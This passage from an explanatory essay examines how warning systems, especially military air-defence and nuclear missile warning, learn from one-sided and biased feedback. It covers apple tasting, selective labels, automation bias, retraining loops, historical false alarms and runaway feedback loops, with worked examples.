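Computer scientists call this asymmetry apple tasting, after *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992). A taster must taste or discard each apple in a series. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the taster never learns whether a discarded apple was good. In a warning system, raising an alarm corresponds to tasting.

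Helmbold and his co-authors found a way to adapt an ordinary learning algorithm to these conditions. Suppose that with full feedback the algorithm would make at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses. As Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the result, the adapted version makes on average no more than this number of mistakes over T events:

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

The square root comes from a trade-off between needless alarms and misses. Suppose the algorithm raises an alarm on a random share q of the events it would otherwise let pass. These tests cause up to q × T needless alarms. Each gap in what the algorithm has learned lasts until a test exposes it, which takes about 1/q misses, so the gaps together cause about M₋/q misses. The sum of needless alarms and misses is smallest when q = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T × M₋).

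If M₊ and M₋ are both 10 and T is 100,000, the best q is 1%, and the limit rises from 20 mistakes to 2,010. The formula weights misses and false alarms equally. A commander who considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm should test 2% of the silent events.

One-sided feedback causes many more mistakes in some problems than in others. If exactly one of a vast number of signatures is hostile, a system with full feedback can stay silent until its first miss, learn which signature it was, and never err again. With one-sided feedback it never finds out about the miss, and Raman and colleagues show that its expected mistakes grow in proportion to √T. If exactly one signature is harmless, one-sided feedback is enough, because the system can raise an alarm on everything and the first false alarm identifies the exception. Peacetime air defence is much closer to the first case.

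An analyst with an archive of stored images can also choose which to examine next. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) study a learner with this choice in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*. For some problems, the choice reduces the growth in mistakes from square-root to logarithmic or slower. By their criterion, though, a single hostile signature still leads to roughly as many mistakes as the square root of the number of images, because no search order reveals where it is.

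### What a partial record can show

Statisticians study the same gap under the name "selective labels". A court can learn whether a defendant will return for trial only by releasing him (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). A bank learns about repayment only on the loans it makes (*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, 2020). *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of police software that registers crime only in the neighbourhoods officers patrol.

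Without assumptions about the unchecked cases, a partial record gives only a range of possible values. In the radar example, the 400 unchecked objects might all be harmless or all be hostile, so the hostile share is between 18% and 58%. Filing them all as harmless sets the share at 18%, the lowest value in that range.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single answer under two assumptions. The first is that, among cases that look the same in the record, the decision to check doesn't depend on whether the case is really hostile. An experienced operator who checks a track because "something felt off" breaks this assumption by acting on information the record lacks. The second is that every kind of case has a real chance of being checked. If crews never check slow tracks over the sea, no calculation can recover whether those tracks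 were hostile.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) warns that the standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when the record contains everything the experts knew. Missing checks of this kind are part of the reason. The paper proposes filling the gaps using cases on which experts consistently make the same decision. In a warning system this would save many checks, but it would also build any blind spot that all the crews share into the training data.

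Differences between crews can also be informative. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that someone else might have labelled a case that one person leaves unlabelled. Suppose two shifts receive similar traffic. The first checks 60 of every 100 tracks and finds 20 hostile, while the second checks 90 and finds 27. If the second shift checks everything the first would have, its 30 extra checks found 7 hostile tracks, so about 23% of the tracks that only the second shift checks are hostile. The status of the ten tracks that neither shift checks remains unknown.

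A partial record also distorts comparisons between an old model and a proposed replacement. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions of the system it is meant to improve. If the new model detects drones that the old one missed, the record has no verdicts for those detections. A tester who treats unlabelled events as harmless will count them as false alarms and may reject the better model.

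### Random checks below the threshold

The direct remedy is to investigate some silent events at random. Crews can't check every kind of event equally often, so developers weight each result by the inverse of its chance of being checked. If N is the total number of events, the estimate is:

hostile share = (1/N) × the sum, over the hostile objects found, of 1 / (chance of a check)

The 1,000 radar objects from the earlier example might include 500 that look suspicious, 200 of them hostile, and 500 that look ordinary, 100 of them hostile. Crews check 80% of the suspicious objects and find 160 hostile, then check 20% of the ordinary ones and find 20. Treating unchecked objects as harmless puts the hostile share at 18% (180 of 1,000). Counting only the checked objects puts it at 36% (180 of 500), because crews checked more of the suspicious ones. Weighting divides each count by the fraction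 of that group checked, so the 160 count as 200 and the 20 as 100, which gives the correct 30%.

The checks need not set off alarms. An analyst can review recorded sensor data the next morning, when no crew is waiting for a decision. But checking a probable gull takes up a camera that could be pointed elsewhere, and reviewing old tracks leaves the analyst less time for new ones.

Finding missed threats takes far more checking when threats are rare. In the radar network described earlier, about 99,890 tracks a day raise no alarm, and on average one hostile track is among them every two days. Checking 1% of these tracks would take about 1,000 checks a day and find a missed threat once every 200 days on average.

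Random checks find more missed threats when they concentrate on silent tracks that score just under the threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 such tracks a day and they include four-fifths of the missed threats. Checking 10% of them takes 100 checks a day and finds a missed threat about every 25 days. A further 99 checks a day, spread over the remaining tracks, would cover 0.1% of them and find a missed threat about once in 27 years. That single discovery would have a weight of 1,000, so it would throw the estimate far off for a long time. Random checks can therefore test a threshold near its current setting with a manageable amount of work, but they provide little information about threats that the model scores close to zero. Developers need other evidence for those, such as test flights by friendly drones.

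Most methods for apple tasting use randomness. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that a deterministic method can also learn wherever learning is possible, though it may make somewhat more mistakes. The proof assumes that some rule of the kind under study fits every event.

### Verdicts that arrive late

Some alarms get a verdict within minutes and others take months. This delay causes bias when it depends on whether the object was hostile. Suppose 30 of last week's 100 alarms were caused by hostile drones. A camera quickly identifies most gulls, so 63 of the 70 harmless objects already have verdicts. Confirming a hostile drone takes wreckage or intelligence, so only 15 of the 30 drones have verdicts. The hostile share of the finished cases is therefore 15 out of 78, or 19% instead of 30%, which is just low enough to silence the alarms in the example above.

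After a strike, a crew can log a destroyed vehicle at once, but evidence that its passengers were civilians may take months to emerge, if anyone collects it.

Developers can wait until nearly every alarm from a period has a verdict, but this delays the response to a new threat. They can also reuse the inverse weights. If half of hostile verdicts and 90% of harmless ones normally arrive within a week, the 15 hostile verdicts count for 30 and the 63 harmless ones for 70, which restores the hostile share to 30%. The correction assumes that the delays don't change, but in a war they probably will. Online advertisers have the same difficulty with customers who respond long after clicking. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising*, reported that 13% of responses came more than two weeks after the click.

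Uneven delays can also change what a system looks for. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military software by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, warns that a model may learn to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm.

### Operators who agree with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, from what they believed was an AI system. The least experienced readers chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

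People also rely on a machine's silence. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a simulated flight task in which students without a warning aid noticed 97% of the events that required a response. Students with an aid noticed only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to flag them. A crew that watches a screen alongside the software may therefore catch fewer of the events the software misses than it would if it worked without the software.

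Even a modest bias can spoil a training record when threats are rare. If operators in the example network wrongly confirm one false alarm in ten, about 10 harmless tracks a day enter the record as hostile, slightly more than the 9.5 real ones. An operator's presence alone doesn't establish that a verdict is independent, and Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) caution in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that it doesn't establish human oversight either.

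An accident during the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how little evidence a crew may have when deciding whether to fire. On 23 March, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, the Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were based on missiles from around the world and were broader than the Iraqi threat required. The crew sent an electronic identification query and received no answer. Their communications equipment was still in transit, so they lacked much of the wider air picture, and they had about a minute to decide.

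The missing answer seemed to support the classification because a missile never answers, but neither does a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed or uses the wrong codes. The crew had no separate observation, such as a visual sighting, to check the software against.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army trained crews to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main phase of the war, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very low error rate was likely to produce a misclassification.

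Both alarms eventually received correct verdicts because allied forces knew their own aircraft were missing. If nobody had looked for the wreckage, the log could have recorded two successful engagements, and a model trained on it would have learned to repeat the mistake.

### Crews who stop believing the alarms

Frequent false alarms can have the opposite effect, known as the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond to fewer alarms or respond more slowly. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students, who were working on another task, alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real.

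If crews did the same in the example network, where 9% of alarms are real, they would investigate about ten a day and find fewer than one hostile track. If they filed the alarms they didn't investigate as false, the record would show under 1% of alarms as real. An update based on that record would raise the threshold or teach the model to ignore tracks it had correctly flagged.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed on whether false alarms make people respond worse to real ones. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American regions and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of false warnings was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens and colleagues, 2009) examined nearly 500 collision alerts, almost half of them false, and found that controllers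 at centres with more false alerts did not respond worse to the real ones. Controllers can see the aircraft on their own screens and often act before the alert, whereas most people under a tornado warning can't see the tornado. Crews with a second source of evidence may likewise tolerate more false alarms than crews who depend on the alarm alone.

### Retraining on verdicts the model has influenced

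When operators confirm false alarms and developers retrain on the results, each version of the model can inherit and amplify the errors of the last. Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated this kind of feedback in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), using the records of 31,269 intensive-care stays in Boston, about 10% of which ended in death. They assumed that doctors give only palliative care to a patient the model wrongly predicts will die, and that the patient then dies. In that case the prediction changes the outcome. An operator who approves a false alarm in a warning system would produce the same wrong label, but would not change what was in the sky.

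When doctors always trusted a simple statistical model, its false-alarm rate started at 20% and rose with each update. Its ability to rank patients by risk stayed stable, so a hospital that monitored only ranking would not have noticed the increase. In another test, a model updated regularly with correct labels did much better than one left unchanged since 1997, but it did worse than the unchanged model when updated with the corrupted labels.

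The amount of trustworthy initial data made a large difference. In another experiment, the researchers kept the threshold fixed and added new cases until a statistical test detected the loop.

| False-alarm rate at start | Original training cases | New cases before detection | False-alarm rate at detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 40 | 25.4% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 440 | 5.1% |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 26.5% |
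| 10% | 1,000 | 60 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 100 | 30 | 45.6% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 20 | 19.2% |

The runs with 1,000 original cases ended before the new data could outweigh the old, so they don't show that a large initial set gives lasting protection. The detection test checks for a sudden rise in the share of positive labels that the model had predicted. In a warning system, it would be a reason to inspect the verdicts if alarms and verdicts suddenly agreed more often.

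The model's false-alarm rate rose more slowly when simulated doctors followed it only part of the time, and its initial error rate mattered more than the doctors' own. Retraining on the past year alone was among the worst methods, although it adapts quickly to drift. A force that retrains on a shorter period of verdicts to keep up with a changing enemy also discards older labels that could dilute recent mistakes.

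In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) tested ways to limit the damage when a model is retrained on its own errors. They assumed the worst case, that every false alarm becomes a wrong label. Choosing the threshold with the best initial score gave a false-alarm rate of 19% on the hospital data. A stricter threshold, with a 9% rate, gave better results in most later years. Large neural networks deteriorated faster than simple models because they could memorise the wrong labels. Frequent updates did no extra harm when developers kept all the old data, but they did when developers trained only on a moving window of recent data.

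Having people correct a random half of a model's errors worked better than halving its false-alarm rate with a stricter threshold, even though both left about the same number of wrong labels at first. A stricter threshold removes only the borderline errors and keeps the ones the model is most confident about. Automatic cleaning was less reliable. On a set of credit records, none of three methods identified the corrupted labels better than chance.

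The most effective repair on the hospital data was to discard every new case that the model had flagged. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) similarly suggests removing outcomes that a model in clinical use may have affected. A hospital can do this because it also learns what happened to the patients its model did not flag. A warning system with one-sided feedback gets nearly all its verdicts from alarms, so discarding the alarms would leave it with only the random checks of events that raised no alarm.

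*Data Feedback Loops*, a 2022 study of models trained partly on their own outputs, proves a limit on how far biases can grow if the model stays consistently calibrated. This condition is hard to verify for a warning system, because checking calibration also requires trustworthy verdicts.

Adam and colleagues therefore suggest asking doctors for their opinion on a random sample of patients before and immediately after they see the model's prediction. The difference measures how much the prediction influences them, and developers can leave unreliable cases out of the next update. Adam and colleagues noted in 2020 that doctors might reject a system that made its decisions partly at random, but this sampling leaves the treatment decision with the doctor. An air-defence unit could similarly give a second analyst a random selection of tracks with the scores hidden. The analyst's judgement could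 still be wrong, but the score would not have influenced it.

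## Missile warning, where no alarm of nuclear attack has been confirmed

A nuclear missile warning system is an extreme case of learning from alarms. Its sensors detect real launches all the time, because countries test missiles, put satellites into orbit and fight regional wars, but none of those launches has been a nuclear attack on the country it protects. A model could therefore be trained on thousands of confirmed launches without a single example of an attack. Most of the public evidence comes from American government documents of the 1980s, and none of it describes a learning model in service.

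US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, issued an instruction on missile warning in 2011. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a partly censored copy and cautions that newer rules may have replaced it. The instruction divides warning into detecting an event against background noise, judging whether it threatens the United States or its allies, and notifying command centres. A system has plenty of real examples from which to learn detection and much of the work of judging where a missile will land, which depends largely on physics. It lacks positive examples only for judging whether a nuclear attack has begun, because no alarm of such an attack has been confirmed.

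### What the 20,784 false indications were

American warning systems produced 20,784 false indications of missile attack from 1977 to 1984, and more than 5% were serious enough to need a second look, according to *Let's go No-LOW*, an article on launching missiles in response to a warning. The article takes these figures from a 1986 newsletter of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group. The figures seem to come from a count of conference calls that was kept by the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning command. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy lieutenant's thesis, gives NORAD's count up to 1983.

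| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The routine conferences add up to 17,796. If the published total is this column plus 1984, that year had 2,988, in line with the years before. The conferences on possible threats add up to 999, or 5.6% of the routine total, which matches the "more than 5%" but does not prove where that figure came from.

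In a routine conference, duty officers at the main command posts discussed something the sensors had picked up. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), found that every routine conference in 1979 and the first half of 1980 followed either a real physical event or a change to the sensors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes such conferences as the normal response to foreign missile launches. Many of the "false indications" were therefore correct detections of launches that threatened nobody, and NORAD did not call them false alarms.

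At least one of the six threat assessment conferences, which brought in senior officers, concerned real missiles. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told the president's national security adviser the next day that the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had correctly detected the launches, but the alarm wrongly indicated a threat. If the record labels the event only as a "false alarm", a model trained on it may learn to discount correct launch detections as well.

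The number of conferences also rose for reasons unrelated to danger. Marsh lists more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests, and new criteria from the Joint Chiefs of Staff for calling a conference. A model trained to predict conferences would partly learn the criteria for calling them.

### What a record without attacks can prove

Statisticians use the rule of three to put a limit on the probability of something that has never happened. Suppose each of n indications has the same probability p of being a real attack, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no attack is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time solves this equation:

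(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 20,784 indications, the 95% upper bound on p is about 1 in 7,000 per indication.

This is a weak assurance, because the United States had about 2,600 indications a year in that period, and a rate of 1 in 7,000 would mean an attack roughly every 2.7 years. The bound also depends on what counts as a trial. Counting more harmless rocket tests would lower it without making anyone safer. If only the 999 possible threats count, the bound rises to 1 in 333, and if only the six threat assessment conferences count, the exact equation gives 39%.

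Counting years avoids that problem. The American missile-warning radars are roughly 65 years old, and 65 years without an attack gives an upper bound of about 4.5% a year. But the rule of three assumes that the probability stays the same, whereas governments decide whether to attack, and a crisis can raise the probability overnight.

### Why a model trained for accuracy would never warn

A model that never warned of an attack would be right on all 20,784 indications in the record. Logistic recalibration also fails, because without any confirmed attacks the shift *a* that best fits the record is minus infinity, which turns every score into zero.

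Developers can prevent this by starting from an assumption about how likely an attack is. Laplace's rule, a method for estimating the probability of rare events, adds one imagined attack and one imagined non-attack to the record, which gives an estimate of 1 in 20,786. Adding half of each instead gives about 1 in 41,570, which halves the estimate although the evidence is the same.

Penalising missed attacks more heavily than false alarms does not help by itself. The record contains no attacks, so a model that never raises an alarm still gets a perfect score, even if the penalty for a missed attack is a million times larger. The penalty has an effect only if developers add simulated attacks to the training data.

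Suppose the developers add 20 simulated attacks. A model that never raises an alarm misses all of them, while another model catches all 20 but raises 100 false alarms. If all errors count equally, the silent model scores better, with 20 errors to 100. If a missed attack counts more than five times as much as a false alarm, the other model scores better. Adding 200 simulated attacks instead of 20 would have the same effect as multiplying the weight of a missed attack by ten. The developers choose both the number of simulated attacks and the weight, and the record contains no confirmed attacks that they could use to correct either choice.

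The right weight also depends on the action an alarm triggers. Telling bomber crews to start their engines does little harm if the alarm is false, but failing to do so in a real attack could mean losing the bombers. If a missed attack is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula given earlier, F / (F + M), gives a threshold of about 0.01%. Launching missiles on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. If that is as bad as failing to launch during a real attack, the threshold is 50%, and if it is worse, the threshold is higher.

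Military practice already includes different thresholds of this kind. The instruction that Hayes analyses allows more false reports about short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, because those troops have little time to take cover, but warning of an attack on the homeland must be "unambiguous". According to the instruction, the rate of mistaken reports can be adjusted but never reduced to zero. People chose these trade-offs, and a model could not have learned them from outcomes, because no country has yet missed a nuclear attack or launched its missiles by mistake.

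### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed what looked like a full-scale Soviet attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the pattern as unmistakably that of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The data came from software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, calls it a distortion to say, as newspapers did, that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The simulation had reached the live display in some unexplained way, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

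According to Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*, officers checked the radars and satellites, found that none had detected a missile, and ended the alert after six minutes. The remedy was a separate test facility, so that simulated attacks no longer had to run on computers in military use. This worked even though nobody knew exactly how the simulated data had leaked.

A faulty chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD continually sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. On 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews started their engines. At one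 point the Pentagon's display showed 220 land-based missiles, all of them already landed, according to a Pentagon memo published by the National Security Archive.

According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers quickly rejected the data because no sensor had detected a launch, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration until the error recurred on 6 June, and traced it to the chip. Engineers added checks that each message was sent as entered, gave NORAD a display of what it was sending, and removed missile counts from the test messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

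NORAD spokesmen told the senators that similar equipment faults might produce false information two or three times a year. Nobody kept records of these faults before June 1980, so a model trained on past alarms would have had no examples of them.

Sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds set off the Soviet satellite alarm of 26 September 1983 by looking like missile launches. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that Soviet designers had tried to prevent such errors by pointing their satellites at the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space and reflections from clouds would be weaker. Screens flashed in front of the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, for about five minutes. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that he decided the alarm was probably false because the United States would begin a war with an overwhelming strike,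 not with "only five missiles". According to later accounts, the problem was fixed by cross-checking with a satellite in a different orbit, which would see the same clouds from another angle.

Petrov's reasoning would have failed in 1979, when the false alarm showed an attack as large as a real one was expected to be. The size of an apparent attack is a useful clue, but an enemy who knew that small attacks were being dismissed as false alarms could begin with a small one.

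A model that adjusted its scores after each false alarm could have become less sensitive to real attacks after 1979, because the simulation behind that year's alarm was designed to look like one. A filter trained on the June 1980 messages might have learned to score reports full of 2s lower, including a true report of 22 missiles. The engineers instead removed the sources of the false data, which left the system as sensitive to real missiles as before.

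### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

American missile warning relies on satellites that detect the heat of a missile's engine and on radars that track the missile itself. The military calls this dual phenomenology, meaning that two different physical effects confirm the same event. Sunlight on clouds can fool a heat sensor but does not produce a radar track of an object flying towards North America. Using two heat-sensing satellites at different angles helps locate a launch more accurately but does not provide this protection, because the same kind of heat source could mislead both.

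Marsh estimated how much the second kind of sensor helps. She counted about one serious false alarm a year and assumed that the alarms were random and independent. An accidental launch would require a second false alarm to overlap the first for at least three minutes, the shortest time in which the United States could fire its missiles. For land-based missiles, which take about half an hour to arrive, the second alarm would have to start within 27 minutes of the first. The probability of that is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005, so it would happen on average once in 19,467 years. If the president were willing to act on one kind of sensor, a false alarm that could lead to war might occur as often as once a year.

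The long wait between double false alarms depends almost entirely on the two kinds of sensor raising false alarms independently. If one false alarm in a hundred had a cause that affected both kinds, a double false alarm would occur about once a century. The six threat assessment conferences are too few to rule this out. None involved a false attack that both kinds of sensor confirmed, but by the equation behind the rule of three, the share with a common cause could still be as high as 39%.

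A shared cause of failure can be hard to notice in advance. Phillips recounts that on 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command lost every line to NORAD and to three missile-warning radar sites at once. The command alerted all its American bases, because the lines were supposed to be independent and only an attack seemed likely to cut them all. In fact, they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

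A learned model that combines satellite and radar data could create a similar hidden connection. Suppose it has learned that a certain kind of flash raises the odds of an attack 100,000-fold, and that the absence of a radar track lowers them only tenfold, because radars miss one attack in ten. A flash without a radar track would still raise the odds 10,000-fold. That result is correct if both numbers are. But if sunlight causes such a flash at an angle absent from the training data, the first number is far too high, and the tenfold reduction is too small to make up for the error. A rule that requires both sensors to detect the missile would prevent a high-confidence warning in the same situation.

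Training can also destroy the independence of satellite and radar warnings before the data are combined. If developers use satellite detections to label the radar data, the radar model will learn to reproduce the satellite's errors. Developers can reduce this risk by training the two models separately, on labels from other sources, and by showing officers both results instead of a single combined score.

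Requiring two sensors to detect an attack raises the chance of missing one and delays confirmation. If each sensor detects 95% of attacks and their misses are independent, both will detect only about 90%. In Marsh's timelines, the second sensor, a radar, confirms the attack between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch. In her example, a submarine-launched missile lands after 12 minutes and firing back takes at least 3, so confirmation at 9.5 minutes would leave the president no time to decide.

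### What machine learning could improve

Having only those few minutes is a large part of the case for using machine learning in nuclear warning. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI to combine data from many sensors, reducing false alarms and confirming real threats faster. It might also help to tell warheads from decoys. They note that Strategic Command's 2025 statement to Congress was the first to include a section on AI in nuclear command. The commander, General Anthony Cotton, called AI "central" to modernising these systems but said that people would keep the final decision on using nuclear weapons. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner also suggest that China may be able to add new technology faster because its system is simpler and has less Cold War equipment to replace.

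It is unclear how far armed forces have integrated advanced AI into nuclear command. Saltini and colleagues consider it highly likely that they are already doing so. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic work with American nuclear laboratories, but those projects involve research and model evaluation, which are very different from putting a model into a warning centre.

The number of launches is another argument for automation. Hayes cites 6 to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at Buckley, the Colorado base that handles data from the warning satellites, and hundreds a day during recent wars. He also doubts that a system designed around ballistic missiles can track cruise missiles and drones. Officers who once held a conference for every foreign launch would struggle to examine each of these events as carefully.

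Detecting launches is a good task for a learning model. Even in 1980, the satellites compared each heat signature with those recorded from earlier Soviet missiles. Every new test adds a signature, and other sensors can often confirm or rule out a launch within the hour. Countries also announce some launches in advance, so developers can check whether the model missed any of them, which partly avoids one-sided feedback. The instruction requires crews to cancel false reports and counts an unreported missile as a mission failure, so the military already recognises the kinds of error the model would need to learn from.

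These examples come from peacetime tests and regional wars. A large attack might involve new missiles, unusual flight paths, jamming and the loss of some sensors, all at once. Simulations can include such conditions, but only the ones their designers think of. A model with an excellent record on thousands of ordinary launches could still fail on an attack, and no one could tell from its record how likely that was.

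The officers of June 1980 dealt well with false data, but Senators Hart and Goldwater noticed an air of confusion afterwards and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. An enemy might create such data deliberately. A model that had learned from the false alarms to lower its scores would then be least likely to warn of the attack.

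## When the system's actions change the data it learns from

Acting on an alarm can change the events that the system watches. A patrol may scare off an ambush. When bomber crews start their engines, as American crews did in June 1980, an opponent who notices may put its own forces on alert. These results enter the training data, and the next version of the model learns from them as if nobody had intervened. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, distinguishes self-fulfilling loops, in which acting on a prediction makes it come true, from self-negating ones, in which acting on it prevents the outcome. The theory comes from computer science, and the experiments are simulations built on police, hospital and image data. No armed force appears to have published measurements of such a loop.

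### Sensors that return to where they found something

Suppose one reconnaissance drone covers two valleys and can visit only one a day. A visit to the north valley finds a hostile vehicle 10% of the time, and a visit to the south valley 11%. Each morning the software picks a valley at random, weighting each by its number of past finds.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the same arrangement for police patrols as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each area. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the patrol to the matching area, and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, they also add another ball of the same colour.

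If crime is equally common in both areas, the final split of patrols depends on chance, because early discoveries determine where patrols go and therefore where they make later discoveries. If the model starts with one ball of each colour, every split between 0 and 100% is equally likely. Starting with more balls keeps the final split closer to the initial one, whether or not the initial one was right.

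If the rates differ at all, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the area with more crime. With the valleys' rates of 10% and 11%, dividing the flights in proportion to the threats would send about 52% of them south, but the urn ends up sending them all there. When the flights are split evenly, the south valley produces 52% of new finds, which makes the next flight slightly more likely to go there, and no later split restores the balance.

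The theorem describes the urn's final state, not how fast the urn reaches it. With rates as close as 10% and 11% and an even start, a rough calculation puts the split at 90% only after the southern finds have grown to about 31 billion times their starting number. Forgetting old records makes the process much faster. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in Oakland, California, using estimates of drug crime, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Based on the true rates, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the busier of two areas, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn moved towards sending all of them there.

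Flying south every day would find 11 vehicles in 100 days, compared with about 10.5 under a proportional split, so it would waste few flights. It would do more harm to the system's estimate for the north valley, which would fall towards zero even though one visit in ten would still find something. If the enemy then moved north, there would be no flights there to detect the move.

To correct the loop, Ensign and colleagues discard some of the discoveries. After a patrol finds a crime, they draw a second ball and add the new one only if its colour differs from the second ball's. An area that receives 90% of the patrols therefore keeps 10% of its discoveries. If 900 of 1,000 flights go north and find 90 vehicles, an average of 9 stay in the record. If the 100 flights south find 11, an average of 9.9 stay. The ratio of 9 to 9.9 equals the true ratio of 10 to 11. The inverse weighting described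 earlier gives the same ratio without discarding about 82 of the 101 finds.

Reports that arrive regardless of where the drone flies also help. In a city these are calls from residents, and in the valleys they could be sightings by troops or another sensor. In the Oakland simulation, weighting these reports equally with the patrols' discoveries reduced the error but did not remove it. According to the paper's formula, the busier area would receive about 60% of patrols instead of the correct 56.7%, if residents report crime at its true rate everywhere.

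The researchers also tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial program that predicted where crime would occur, without changing the program. When they filtered the discoveries before each round of training, the predictions fluctuated around the correct ratio. The correction assumes that a patrol is equally good at finding crime in both areas. A drone that can see half the vehicles in a forested valley and nearly all of them in a bare one would still produce a wrong ratio, because the correction accounts for how often the drone flew over each valley, not how much it could see there.

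### Responses that prevent the attack

Some responses leave evidence that the alarm was right, such as the wreckage of a drone that a crew shot down. But if the enemy abandons an ambush when a patrol appears, there may be no evidence, and the log will then show a false alarm.

Suppose a pattern of radio traffic appears 100 times a season along a supply road, and 40 of those appearances would lead to an ambush if the army did not respond. The system raises an alarm when it estimates the risk at more than 20%, and the army sends a patrol after each alarm. Patrols prevent three quarters of the ambushes, so only 10 take place, and 10% of the alarms are recorded as correct. Recalibration then lowers the estimated risk from 40% to 10%. The next season the pattern raises no alarm and no patrols go out, so there are 40 ambushes. Ambushes are easy to notice, so these misses are recorded, and the estimate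 returns to 40%.

| Season | Estimated risk at the start | Patrols sent | Ambushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 10 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 40 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | 10% | No | 40 |

Over ten seasons, the cycle leads to 250 ambushes, whereas steady patrols would have kept the number to 100. Every verdict in the record was correct about whether an ambush happened, but the developers mistook the risk with a patrol on the road for the risk without one. A drift detector would make matters worse, since it would detect the gap between the stated risk of 40% and the observed rate of 10% and prompt the recalibration that stops the patrols.

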